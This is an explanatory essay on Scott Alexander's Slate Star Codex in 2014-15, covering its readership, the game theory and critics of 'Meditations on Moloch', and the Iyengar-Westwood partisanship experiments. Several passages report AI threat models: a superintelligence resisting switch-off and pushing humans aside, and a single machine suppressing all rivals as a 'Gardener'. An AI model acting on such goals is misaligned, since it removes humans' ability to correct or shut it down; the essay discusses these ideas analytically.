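# Slate Star Codex in 2014 and 2015: three essays and how "Moloch" came to describe the AI race

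## The blog and its readers

Slate Star Codex was a blog about science, psychiatry, politics and the future that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote from February 2013 until June 2020. In the second half of 2014 he published three essays that people still cite: "Meditations on Moloch", "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup" and "The Toxoplasma of Rage". The last two deal with political hostility. "Meditations on Moloch" is about competition that nobody wants but nobody can leave, which Alexander personified as Moloch, a figure he took from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". People who worry about the race to build artificial intelligence have since adopted the name.

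"Scott Alexander" is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind. According to his biography on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he studied philosophy as an undergraduate, finished medical school at University College Cork in Ireland in 2012 and did his residency at a hospital in Michigan. He therefore wrote the three essays in his spare time as a junior doctor.

Before Slate Star Codex, Alexander had kept a LiveJournal and written under the name Yvain for LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set up in 2009. The magazine Asterisk traces this kind of writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases where Yudkowsky was a leading contributor. It places Alexander among LessWrong's top writers within a few years of the forum's start. The readers and writers around these sites became known as the rationalist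 community.

Alexander was 28 when he began Slate Star Codex. The EA Forum bibliography dates his first post to 12 February 2013. In June 2020 he took the blog down because, he said, a New York Times reporter intended to print his full name. It had 1,557 posts by then, according to *Still Alive*, the essay that opened his next blog, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. He put the old posts back online, and they are still there. In 2025 he co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop.

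### Superintelligence in 2014

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky had been arguing for about a decade that the first one might well kill everybody, and regular readers of LessWrong knew his argument. On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and a system can be highly skilled whatever its goals are. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so an AI with a harmless-sounding aim could still have reason to push humans out of the way. If it could also improve its own design, it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could correct a mistake. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on how to give such a system goals that humans could live with.

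In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. The book brought that argument to readers who had never heard of LessWrong. "Meditations on Moloch" came out on 30 July.

The community was less united on AI risk than its reputation suggests. LessWrong's *2014 Survey Results* cover 1,503 people. When asked to pick a type of global catastrophic risk, 16.2% chose unfriendly AI, fewer than chose a bioengineered pandemic (20.6%) and about as many as chose nuclear war (15.8%). Their median date for the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, was 2090, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2060 to 2150. They rated MIRI's mission 3.9 out of 5 and its effectiveness 3.2. About a thousand people answered a question about donations to MIRI and a sister organisation,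 and at least three quarters of them had given nothing.

These readers were young, with an average age just under 28, and 87% were male. Nearly a third worked in practical computing. Most called themselves social democrats or liberals, a quarter libertarians, and fewer than one in twenty conservatives. Alexander could assume that they would take superintelligence seriously as a topic, but not that they expected it soon or had done anything about it.

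### The prisoner's dilemma

He could also assume his readers knew some game theory, partly because he had taught it to them. His 2012 *Introduction To Game Theory (Sequence)*, written as Yvain, covered Nash equilibria, signalling, auctions and voting systems. It gave two posts to the prisoner's dilemma, the game on which all the later argument about Moloch rests. LessWrong dates the first of those posts to 30 June 2012.

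Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which hoped that game theory might apply to nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two parties each choose to cooperate or to defect. Neither can bind the other to a choice. With one convenient set of payoffs, where a higher number is better, the game looks like this:

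| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A defects** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 2 each, and both regret it because they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Neither can fix this alone, because if A switches to cooperating while B keeps defecting, A drops from 2 to 1.

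Neither party in this story has made a mistake or wishes the other harm, so advice to be wiser or kinder doesn't help much unless it changes the payoffs. A penalty can change them. Suppose both parties accept an enforcer who fines every defector an amount *f*. Defecting then yields 4 − *f* against a cooperator and 2 − *f* against a defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 1, so any fine above 1 makes cooperating the better choice in both cases. Coordination means any arrangement that lets parties change course together, whether by law, custom or contract. Even ordinary trade needs some of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people would each gain by swapping caps, but each would do better still by keeping the old cap and receiving the other one too.

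### Counting the readers

Nobody can say with much confidence how many people read the three essays when they were new. Neither the blog's 2017 reader survey nor the most thorough later study of its comments gives total page views for 2014 or 2015. In "The Toxoplasma of Rage", Alexander ranked subjects by traffic, but the ranking doesn't show how many people read the essays.

Comment counts are better evidence of growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader's entry in a contest that Alexander runs, plots the average number of comments per post each month, using 2,460 posts and about 1.8 million comments from his two blogs. The average starts low in 2013, rises steeply in 2014 and 2015, and peaks in April 2016. For the next three years it stays at around 400 to 600 comments a post. The rise in 2014 and 2015 is well documented, but the reviewer gives no figures for its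 size.

Comments are also an unreliable measure of readership. About 40% of commenters commented exactly once. Of the 5,335 respondents to the 2017 survey whose answers about commenting Alexander could use, 54 commented once a week and 45 many times a week, together under 2%. A fairly small number of frequent commenters could have produced most of the curve.

On 2 January 2015 the essayist Kevin Simler called Slate Star Codex his favourite blog in *2014 Meta*, a review of his year on Melting Asphalt, and picked out five of its posts, including all three essays. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 40 people had found the forum through Slate Star Codex, more than through any other blog or site on the list of blog referrals, though 385 had come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. At least one respondent gave "anti-Molochist" as a religious denomination, a joke that depended on other people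 having read an essay only a few months old.

The larger numbers come from later surveys. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) drew on 5,500 people who answered that January, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) reported 8,043 respondents for the 2020 survey. Respondents were volunteers, so these counts give a minimum for the readership but little indication of its true size, and they can't be projected back to 2014.

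The 2017 respondents had a mean age of 30.6 and leaned left, with 59% placing themselves clearly left of centre and 32% on the right. They also reported a mean IQ of 138.5, which some commenters refused to believe. Alexander defended the figure, arguing that it fitted the respondents' SAT scores, which were also self-reported. He mentioned that he knew that some big venture capitalists read the blog.

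Praise from better-known writers also mostly dates from these later years. A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2017) had only just learned in April 2017 that Alexander scored his own forecasts every year, and admired him for it. In 2018 the economist Tyler Cowen called him "a thinker who is influential among other writers". The New York Times reported in 2021 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, considered the blog essential reading among people in the technology industry. This is good evidence of the blog's later standing, but its audience in the summer of 2014 was probably a good deal smaller and closer to LessWrong.

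### Were 2014 and 2015 the peak?

Many readers think the blog was at its best around the time of the three essays. Subscribers kept asking Alexander why he no longer wrote articles like those from about 2013 to 2016, and he responded in 2022 with *Why Do I Suck?* on Astral Codex Ten. He called the evidence of a decline "mixed". In a reader survey about six months earlier, most people had rated the quality of his writing as about the same, and the minority who saw a difference mostly leaned towards "worse".

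The survey doesn't settle the question, as the Astral Codex Ten reviewer pointed out in 2025. Readers compared the new blog with the old one, so anyone who thought the decline began in 2016, halfway through the old blog's life, had no way to report it.

Alexander himself offered several explanations. The most persuasive is that he started with a backlog. He had spent his twenties forming opinions, published them in about five hundred essays, and then had to find new ones at a rate of two a week. The rationalist community had also accumulated ideas from journals and obscure books that most people had never come across, and he was the best-known blogger drawing on them. He also thought that science journalism had improved, so he stood out less. He had lost the urge to attack the social justice movement once everybody else was doing it. Hostile reactions had made his style somewhat less odd,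 and as the blog grew, remarks that had passed for thinking aloud could look like public pronouncements. He had settled the large questions to his own satisfaction and now preferred smaller ones. He did not think that moving to California, moving to Substack or the quarrel with The New York Times had much to do with it, though he left readers to decide how far to trust him about the quarrel.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten replied that the decline might not be real. One argued that people compare a new post with the best thing Scott Alexander ever wrote, when they should compare it with a random post from 2015. Others blamed selective memory, or regression to the mean, which implies that anyone who subscribes because of an exceptional run of essays should expect to like the next ones less. One reader had gone through the best of seven or eight years in a few weeks and then found the normal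 pace slow. These effects would make readers report a decline even if the typical post had not changed. They can't explain why the famous posts bunch together in one year, and several commenters who defended the recent work agreed that a disproportionate share of the best posts were early.

The comment study dates the blog's run of celebrated posts to 2014, ending with "The Toxoplasma of Rage" or with "Untitled" soon after. Comments per post peaked more than a year later, in April 2016. A composite score for comment quality, based on measures of depth, openness, politeness and complexity, was highest from 2016 to 2018. On the study author's own reading, 2015 was a weaker year for important posts than 2016, which counts against treating 2014 and 2015 as a single golden age.

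The fall in comments per post after April 2016 may reflect how often Alexander posted, so it doesn't show that the essays got worse. He posted less than ever that month, probably because he was travelling, and soon afterwards went from one open discussion thread a fortnight to two a week. If readers have a roughly fixed amount of time for commenting, the average falls as the number of posts rises. The reviewer favoured this explanation, combined with Donald Trump's arrival as a subject that crowded out others, but admitted that the evidence for the Trump part was mixed.

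The claim holds for 2014 if "peak" means the density of essays that people still cite. That judgement comes from admirers, but it is widely shared. The claim is probably false for readership, since every existing count is higher in later years.

### From the blog to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and part of it treats risks from AI as a leading priority. In 2017 the organisation Rethink Charity asked effective altruists how they had first heard of the movement. Slate Star Codex, a blog written by one man, came fourth, behind personal contact, LessWrong, and a catch-all category for other books, articles and blog posts. It came just ahead of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives effective altruists career advice and exists partly to recruit them. The answers cover people who joined at any time up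 to 2017, and don't show how many arrived in 2014 or which posts brought them.

Of about 3,500 people with usable answers in the 2017 Slate Star Codex survey, 358 gave a tenth or more of their income to charity, while the median respondent with a job gave 0.7%. No survey from these years measured how many people came to AI safety through the blog. The 2017 survey included a question about how worried readers were about superintelligent AI, and the first commenter under the results was surprised at how middling the answers were.

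## Meditations on Moloch: the argument and the replies

In the second part of "Howl", Ginsberg blames a monster called Moloch for prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Many commentators read Moloch as capitalism. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, thought capitalism was a big part of it but not all of it. He wanted to answer a question he took from C. S. Lewis: if the earth could be fair and its people glad and wise, what prevents it? He added a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, the holy book of a parody religion, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other though nobody wants it, and she replies that in that case they should stop.

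Alexander's explanation for why they don't is Moloch, his name for incentives that lead a group to an outcome none of its members wants. He thought that talking about these incentives as though they were a demon makes it easier to see that nobody is in charge. On the EA Forum, under *Scott Alexander Meditations on Moloch*, one reader said the essay had taught them that much of what is wrong with the world is nobody's fault. Another came away confused, understandably, since the essay is long and includes a vision in Las Vegas and a Lovecraft story between its fourteen examples and its conclusion.

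His first illustration, developed from a remark of Bostrom's, is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks, criticises or fails to enforce a rule. All the citizens hate this, but each obeys out of fear of the others.

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone. Alexander does not discuss how the citizens' situation differs from the prisoner's dilemma. If all the citizens stopped on the same day, none of them would have a reason to start again, so they only need a way to stop together. Two prisoners who agreed to cooperate would each still gain by cheating, so they need someone to enforce the deal.

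A libertarian blogger who answered the essay almost line by line in late 2015 thought the country would soon collapse. Somebody would say over dinner that the system was nonsense, the family wouldn't kill one of its own, and the idea would spread from one trusted circle to the next. That works if nobody informs on anyone. If a dissident talks to twenty people and each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all twenty do is about 36%. The blogger later admitted assuming perfect loyalty, and added that real dictatorships last because many of their subjects believe in them.

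### The multipolar trap

Alexander calls such situations "multipolar traps", and most of his examples share a pattern. Several parties compete for something, and one finds a way to do better by giving up something else that they all value. The others have to copy it or drop out. In the end, their relative positions are the same as before, but they have all lost the thing they gave up. The process repeats when the next opportunity comes along.

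He offers no formal model, but a simple one can show how such a trap works. Suppose ten firms split $100 of profit in proportion to their strength, so that equal firms get $10 each. Any firm can double its strength by giving up something its owner values at $4, such as decent working conditions. The first to do so gets two elevenths of the profit, about $18.20, or $14.20 after subtracting the $4. Once nine firms have done it, the last holdout gets only about $5.30 and could net $6 by joining in. So all ten do it, and each ends up $4 worse off than at the start. Competition doesn't always create this trap. If the owners valued working conditions at $9, nobody would move first, because $18.20 minus $9 is less than $10.

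His purest case is a story about rats on an unspoilt island. The first rats have plenty to eat and spend their days composing great works of art. Each has a dozen children, and so do the children, until there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed. After that, some of each generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members starve.

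The sect needs only a slight advantage to take over. If it starts at 1% of the population and grows 5% faster per generation than everyone else, it makes up 99% after about 190 generations. By then the island still holds ten thousand rats, but they live at subsistence and hardly any of them make art. Any sect that revives art dies out again, and so does any sect that limits its births or rations the island's nuts. A sect that takes to cannibalism may well spread. One reader suggested that art would return as courtship, since a rat that painted itself with bigger muscles might find more mates. That may be right, but only the kinds of art that help rats breed would return.

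After nearly every example, Alexander contrasts two points of view. Someone with what he calls a god's-eye view of the island could choose a small and comfortable population, but no rat inside the system can. His clearest numerical example is a story about fish farms that he had used before, in an FAQ criticising libertarianism. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so with no filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches it off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, however many others are filtering, so they all switch off their filters and go back to earning nothing.

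The fish farms are a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and the game theory is standard. The rats don't reason about payoffs. Natural selection replaces the ones that paint, a mechanism biologists also know well. A contract might save the fish farmers, but it would do nothing for the rats or for the cancer cells in another example. Some cases fit neither mechanism very well. In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders both have to pay, and people can end up paying $10 for a $1 bill, but anyone who understood the rules beforehand could decline to bid.

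In ten of the fourteen examples, Alexander considers the competition intense enough to make competitors give up every value they can trade for an advantage. Besides the ones above, these examples include sweatshops, arms races, the spread of farming, families taking second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and governments cutting taxes to attract business.

In the other four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), something outside the competition, usually social stigma, stops the decline but leaves waste that nobody can fix alone. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics publishes fewer striking results, so each waits for the others. Only 9% of Americans approved of Congress, but 62% of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person, and elections depend on the second figure.

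A reader objected that scientists don't have to wait. They can praise colleagues who are slightly stricter than average and criticise those who are laxer, which requires little sacrifice and gradually raises the standard for everyone. This seems right, and it suggests some of the four cases are more like slow problems than traps.

### What holds the traps back

Alexander gives four reasons why most people don't live like the rats. One is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have plenty to eat until others arrive. He thinks humanity is now in a similar period of plenty, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time.

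Physical limits also help. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so beyond some point cruelty lowers his profit. Following the historian John Moes, Alexander also argued that the harsh slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. His 2015 critic pointed out that the economic historian Robert Fogel had found the opposite. If Fogel was right, this limit protects people less than Alexander thought.

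Some competitions happen to serve human values. An Ethiopian coffee plantation can't let its coffee get too bad or its wages too low, because it would lose its customers or its workers. Democracy works similarly, because politicians need votes. Alexander considers this overlap between competition and human values one of civilisation's greatest achievements, but also very fragile. For example, the plantation has a reason to use a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers sick, if the customers don't know.

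The last of the four restraints is coordination, the only one he calls a good reason. It requires an agreement and some means of enforcing it. Governments have both, but so do guilds, religions, and students who shun classmates for cheating.

Alexander thinks technology weakens all four restraints. Drugs and tracking devices could push workers past their old physical limits. A woman can have about one baby every nine months, but a digital mind could copy itself as fast as it found hardware, and the copies would soon use up any surplus. Once robots do every job better and more cheaply, firms no longer need to please workers, who then can't afford to buy what the firms sell. Better propaganda lets politicians win votes without governing well. Alexander admits that the internet helps people organise, but it also allows untraceable markets that no government can shut down. A superintelligence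 would by definition be stronger than everyone trying to restrain it.

Here Alexander moves from game theory to forecasting. Each of these things could happen, but he gives no estimate of how fast, and he spends much less time on technology that helps people keep agreements, for instance by making cheats easier to catch. One of his examples shows how a restraint can hold. The Quiverfull movement encourages Christians to have as many children as possible, and its supporters calculated that if 2% of the population had eight children per couple and everyone else had two, that 2% would grow to half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is correct if the children stay in the movement. If 80% of them leave, eight children per couple produce only 1.6 new members to replace two parents, and the movement shrinks unless it wins converts.

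Alexander saw two likely endings if nothing changed. A superintelligence with some arbitrary goal might convert everything into paperclips, as Yudkowsky feared. Or digital copies of human minds might compete until they had edited out every trait of their own that didn't help them win, perhaps including consciousness.

### Kings and walled gardens

If coordination is the only lasting remedy, a single ruler with total power starts to look attractive. Alexander took this idea seriously enough to worry some readers. He wrote that a monarch has already won every competition and so is free of the incentives that constrain everyone else. But the country then depends on the whims of one person, who might be someone like Stalin.

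Several commenters thought the argument failed before it got to Stalin, because a king needs generals, officials and courtiers and competes every day to stop them replacing him. They cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, which argues that autocrats and elected leaders differ mainly in how many people they have to satisfy. They were right about real monarchs. The best reply on Alexander's behalf is that his conclusion doesn't depend on kings. He rejects monarchy himself a few pages later, for a different reason.

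That reason comes up in his quarrel with the neoreactionaries, an online movement hostile to democracy. He had published a long rebuttal of their views, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, in October 2013. By March 2014 he no longer endorsed parts of it and agreed that he had wrongly treated the whole movement as followers of one writer, Michael Anissimov.

The philosopher Nick Land, the best known of the group, held that societies should submit to "Gnon", his backwards abbreviation for Nature and Nature's God. He thought a country that supports people who can't support themselves is defying natural law and will decline. Alexander answered that submission would protect a society for a short time at most, because the same process that rewards it will later destroy it. He also thought Land had missed Yudkowsky's point about intelligence and goals, which is that whatever wins the competition needn't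 care about anything worth caring about. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards asked whether Alexander was too friendly to Land. They had some reason to ask, since he put Land 99.9% of the way to the truth, but he rejected Land's conclusion outright.

Warg Franklin, another neoreactionary, wanted to tame these forces instead of obeying them. He proposed a strong hierarchical state that would wall itself off and control markets, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. Alexander warmly praised this proposal and called it the strongest argument for authoritarianism. But he objected that foreign armies, companies and diseases would go on competing with the walled state, which could lose, join the race, or spend more and more of its wealth on the wall. Its rulers would have less and less choice about how anyone inside lived.

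### The Gardener

Because a garden would have to cover everything, Alexander concludes that the only escape is to install a Gardener over the whole universe, a power that permanently ends competition and looks after human values. He thinks a superintelligence could do this, because the rapid self-improvement that Yudkowsky feared might also put one machine far enough ahead to suppress every rival. Art, love and science would be safe if that machine shared human values. Alexander calls this hope Elua, after a gentle god in a series of fantasy novels.

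Game theory supports a modest part of this, namely that an enforcer's fines can make cooperation worthwhile. It doesn't show that there must be only one enforcer, or that people can build one with the right goals. The claim that a single machine would pull far ahead is a prediction about technology, and Hanson had disputed it at length with Yudkowsky. Alexander himself said that if several machines took off at once, humanity would be doomed.

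The 2015 critic preferred many overlapping institutions to one ruler, with lakes, streets and the atmosphere run by the people who use them. For the fish farms this meant a contract that binds nobody until all thousand farmers sign, with a court to fine anyone who later cheats. It's a good design because there are no filters until everyone signs, so a farmer can't refuse and still benefit from the others' filters. But it relies on the court, and Alexander had already counted agreements with enforcement as coordination. A commenter made a similar point about Port Lameron Harbor, where local fishers manage their own waters along eleven miles of coast and defend them against outsiders.

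So the two sides agree on more than it seems. They differ on whether such arrangements can keep up with technology and whether they can ever cover everyone, and Alexander doesn't show that either is impossible.

### How selfish are people?

The same critic mainly complained that Alexander had assumed people are 100% selfish, when 95% would be closer to the truth and would make cooperation possible. Real prisoners often cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma. Most of life is also a repeated game. Suppose two players each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. With the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector) and a probability *p* of another round after each one, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting now is worth 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p*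 is one half or more. This result is as well established as the dilemma itself, but Alexander says little about it.

Retaliation works less well in a large group. A thousand fish farmers may not notice who has switched off a filter, and if they all retaliate by polluting, they hurt themselves. A little altruism isn't enough to keep the filters running either. Running a filter costs a farmer $299 net and benefits the other 999 farmers by $1 each, so farmers would do it voluntarily only if they valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more, and five cents would be far too little. Mild altruism is more useful for getting people to set up rules and punish those who break them, which was also the critic's more careful claim.

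Selfishness matters even less where competition removes the losers. Alexander's sweatshop owner may be a kind man who would like to pay more, but if he does, cheaper rivals bankrupt him. The critic replied that real markets are seldom that competitive, and that rivals sometimes stop competing, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did when they merged in 2000. The critic also suggested that the owner may not want to pay more, in which case nobody is trapped and low wages reflect his preference.

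That second answer is a useful test for any supposed case of Moloch, because people are in a trap only if they would choose differently when able to act together. Corporate welfare probably fails the test, since the companies that receive it want it. The evidence on governments racing to the bottom is mixed. Research the critic cited found such a race in employment protection in some countries, but not in air pollution in developing countries.

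Very Bad Wizards also asked whether Alexander had ignored Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve norms, and Robert Frank, an economist who wrote about how emotions help people keep commitments. Alexander did mention traditions and social codes as restraints, but didn't ask how they arise or why they last.

### Why the ruin has not come

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, checked the fourteen examples against the world. Coffee isn't regularly poisoned. Dollar auctions are rare. Most cells aren't cancerous, and most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, low enough that the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Scientists have worked together against bad statistics. Mowshowitz didn't count Congress as a success, though he could imagine much worse ones.

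He traced the gloom to a hidden assumption of perfect competition, which in economics means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and complete information. Such a market forces prices down to the cost of production, and a firm in it has to make every sacrifice that gives it an edge. Hardly any part of life is like that, yet people who despair about Moloch reason as if all of it were. He added that the list of four restraints is incomplete. He also suggested that people who give up everything they value usually do so to show others that they have, because the sacrifice is hardly ever more efficient, but he acknowledged that he hadn't yet justified this claim.

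Alexander could reply that he had never predicted ruin by 2019. He offers his four restraints to explain why life is still tolerable, and he warns about what happens when they give way. Mowshowitz granted this, and wrote that humanity's good record wouldn't help against an artificial general intelligence. His evidence therefore doesn't refute the long-run forecast. It does count against the passages where Alexander writes as though companies and governments already sacrifice every value they can, and against reading the essay as a description of ordinary life, as some did.

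### Alexander's later versions

Mowshowitz wanted to know how Elua keeps winning. Alexander had already offered an answer in a fable, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (Alexander, 2015). In it, a Goddess of Cancer orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, without asking them to disobey, shows single cells that they can multiply better by joining into bodies, then shows animals the advantages of packs and human tribes the advantages of trade. Eventually cooperation changes them so much that the original order no longer controls them. Some readers noticed that the fable ends with people spreading across the stars, which looks much like multiplying and conquering, and that it leaves out the other species that fare badly along the way.

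Alexander explained the mechanism in *Studies On Slack* (2020). Competition can happen on two levels at once. Cells compete inside a body, but bodies also compete with each other, and a body whose cells multiply unchecked dies. Evolution therefore favours bodies with rules against cancer and immune systems to enforce them. Companies and countries can develop rules in the same way. Without shared rules, selection for the good of the group tends to fail. He described an experiment in which scientists killed off any group of insects that grew too large, hoping to breed insects that had fewer young. Instead, the insects evolved to eat each other's young, much like his cannibal rats.

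The 2020 essay also revises what he had said about competition. "Slack", a term he took from Mowshowitz, means freedom from competitive pressure. In one example, animals need three separate mutations to get an eye, and each part requires 1% more food but is useless without the others. If the fittest always win, an animal with one part dies and eyes never evolve. With some slack, a few such animals survive long enough for the other parts to appear, and their sighted descendants then outcompete the rest. In 2014 Alexander had treated the leanest competitor as the eventual winner. By 2020 he thought that too much competition can keep competitors weak, citing Toyota, which learned to build better cars while tariffs protected it from American rivals. This weakens his earlier case against Franklin, because a walled garden might sometimes become stronger than its neighbours.

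A commenter on LessWrong thought the eye example made things look too easy. Real evolution can move in hundreds of thousands of directions, so the hard part is finding the right one. Animals with unlimited slack would wander. By the same reasoning, a government that shields companies at random will mostly get bad companies. Alexander had said that some competition must remain, but he said less about how anyone picks the direction.

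Selection between groups also needs several groups, and enough time for the bad ones to fail. On another of his imaginary planets, a solar flare once an eon kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Shields use 1% more energy, so between flares the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones. When the flare comes, only a few chance mutants survive to repopulate the planet, and if there are too few, the species dies out.

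## The two essays on political hostility

Two months after "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander published *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup* (2014), an essay about whom people hate. It opens with a detective story by G. K. Chesterton in which townspeople gladly forgive a nobleman for killing his worthless brother in a duel. When they learn that the worthless brother was the killer, they want to lynch him. Chesterton's priest, Father Brown, tells them that they pardon only the sins they don't really think are sinful.

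Alexander holds tolerance to the same standard. He defines it as respect and kindness towards an outgroup, so nobody earns credit for tolerating people they already like. In his parable, an emperor lists the minorities he has tolerated and asks the Zen master Bodhidharma how much merit he has gained. Bodhidharma says none, because the emperor never had anything against them. Alexander grants that the emperor's kindness does just as much good either way, but denies that it is a virtue.

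### Outgroups and tribes

Psychologists normally use "outgroup" for any group a person doesn't belong to. Alexander means the groups a person dislikes, and he thinks these are usually nearby and fairly similar. The Nazis got along with the Japanese but murdered German Jews, who spoke their language and shared much of their culture. His other examples are Northern Ireland, Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Distant peoples can become friends as soon as they are useful, as the Irish and the Sikhs did when Britain needed soldiers for the world wars.

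He divides Americans into tribes that differ in their whole way of life. The Red Tribe is conservative and evangelical, owns guns, drives SUVs and listens to country music. The Blue Tribe is liberal, vaguely agnostic and highly educated, and drives Priuses. He also briefly mentions a half-formed Grey Tribe of libertarian atheists who read blogs, drink the meal replacement Soylent and use Uber.

The tribes hardly mix. Alexander knew about 150 people and was confident that none of them was a creationist, although Gallup put creationists at 46% of Americans. If he had drawn his friends at random from a country that was half creationist, the odds against having no creationists among them would be about 10^45 to 1. People don't choose friends at random, so the calculation only illustrates how thoroughly they sort themselves without trying to.

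This picture doesn't fit well with Alexander's theory of outgroups. If people hate those who are near and similar, two tribes that differ in religion, food and music and almost never meet should get along well. Red and Blue Americans do look similar by world standards, and they have to share a government. But then much of the hostility may come from competition for power, which Alexander barely discusses.

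Alexander's most memorable evidence is how people reacted to two deaths. When Osama bin Laden died, some readers thought Alexander was celebrating and rebuked him. The people he considered intelligent and thoughtful were disgusted that anyone could rejoice at a death. When Margaret Thatcher died a few years later, the same people quoted "Ding Dong, The Witch Is Dead" and shared videos of street parties, and none of them objected. Most would have agreed that bin Laden was worse. Alexander concluded that bin Laden was too remote for them to hate, and that the Blue Tribe's real outgroup is the Red Tribe.

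This comparison relies on one man's recollection of his Facebook feed. Thatcher had also governed a country for years, so people could be angry about what she did, not just the kind of person she was. But Alexander also points out that loudly hating Islamic State marks a person as Red, which gives Blue commentators a reason to hold back. The disgust after bin Laden's death may have worked the same way, since it was directed at the Americans who were celebrating.

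### The experiments on party and race

For firmer evidence, Alexander relied on a 2014 paper by two political scientists, Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood. *Fear and Loathing Across Party Lines* compared partisan bias with racial bias, and the American Journal of Political Science published it the following year.

They first gave about 2,000 adults a pair of timed sorting tests. Someone who sorts a Republican symbol faster when "Republican" shares a key with "good" probably automatically associates Republicans with good things. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the party test was 0.95 standard deviations, and the gap between black and white participants on the race test was 0.61. Alexander quoted both numbers correctly. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Republican would score as more pro-Republican than a randomly chosen Democrat about 75% of the time. The equivalent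 figure for race is about 67%.

These figures measure the distance between two groups of respondents, although Alexander called them the size of people's bias. The distance for race is smaller partly because black participants had only a weak preference for their own group. His conclusion still holds, because white participants averaged 0.16 in favour of whites, while Democrats averaged 0.23 and Republicans 0.27 in favour of their own parties. The party test used mascots and other party symbols, so it may measure feelings towards parties more than feelings towards their voters.

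In the second experiment, 1,021 people chose which of two high-school seniors should receive a scholarship. They heard that an anonymous donor had given $30,000 and that the committee was deadlocked. Some chose between the president of the Young Democrats and the president of the Young Republicans. Others chose between a white student and a black student, whose names and clubs indicated their race. Alexander wrote incorrectly that photographs did this. The researchers also varied the students' grades.

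| Participants and their choice | Alexander | Iyengar and Westwood |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats choosing the Democrat | about 80–20 | 79–21 |
| Republicans choosing the Republican | 69–31 | 80–20 |
| Republican leaners choosing the Republican | – | 69–31 |
| White participants choosing the black student | 56–44 | 56–44 |
| Black participants choosing the black student | – | 73–27 |

Alexander seems to have copied the wrong row. The 69–31 split belongs to 39 people who only leaned Republican, and the June 2014 draft had the same figures as the published paper. The error makes Democrats look more prejudiced than Republicans, in an essay about the prejudices of the Blue Tribe. He also left out the black participants, for whom race mattered nearly as much as party did for partisans.

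Grades made no significant difference to the partisans. Iyengar and Westwood estimated that a Democrat had only a 30% chance of choosing a Republican with better grades. White participants did respond to merit, picking the white student 64% of the time when he had the better record.

A third experiment, which Alexander mentioned without describing, gave people $10 a round to share with a stranger. Members of both parties gave 68 cents more to a stranger from their own side, while race made no significant difference. The last experiment added strangers whose party was unknown, to separate liking for one's own side from dislike of the other. When the stranger couldn't send money back, people gave allies 67 cents more than they gave someone of unknown party, and opponents 63 cents less. When the stranger could send money back, the extra amount for allies fell to 30 cents, but opponents still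 got 63 cents less. Partisans therefore seem to dislike the other side as well as favor their own.

Iyengar and Westwood attributed the contrast with race mainly to social norms. Americans are ashamed to discriminate by race, but political leaders openly encourage contempt for the other party. So the scholarship results partly measure which prejudices people are willing to show. Alexander went further, writing that the attitudes behind partisan prejudice are stronger than those behind racism. The sorting test gives him some support because it is harder to fake. He added that racism does more harm because all of it falls on a few disadvantaged groups.

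Unlike race, which people can usually see, a person's party is something others have to find out. The experiments stated each person's party in writing, so they can't show how often party affects the way people are treated in ordinary life. The Polarization Research Lab has suggested studying how accurately people guess each other's politics.

Later work makes it harder to single out the left. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments on whether people judge the same information more favorably when it supports their politics, and found this bias among liberals and conservatives alike. Iyengar and Westwood had also found roughly equal hostility in the two parties, though among strong partisans, Republicans were more hostile.

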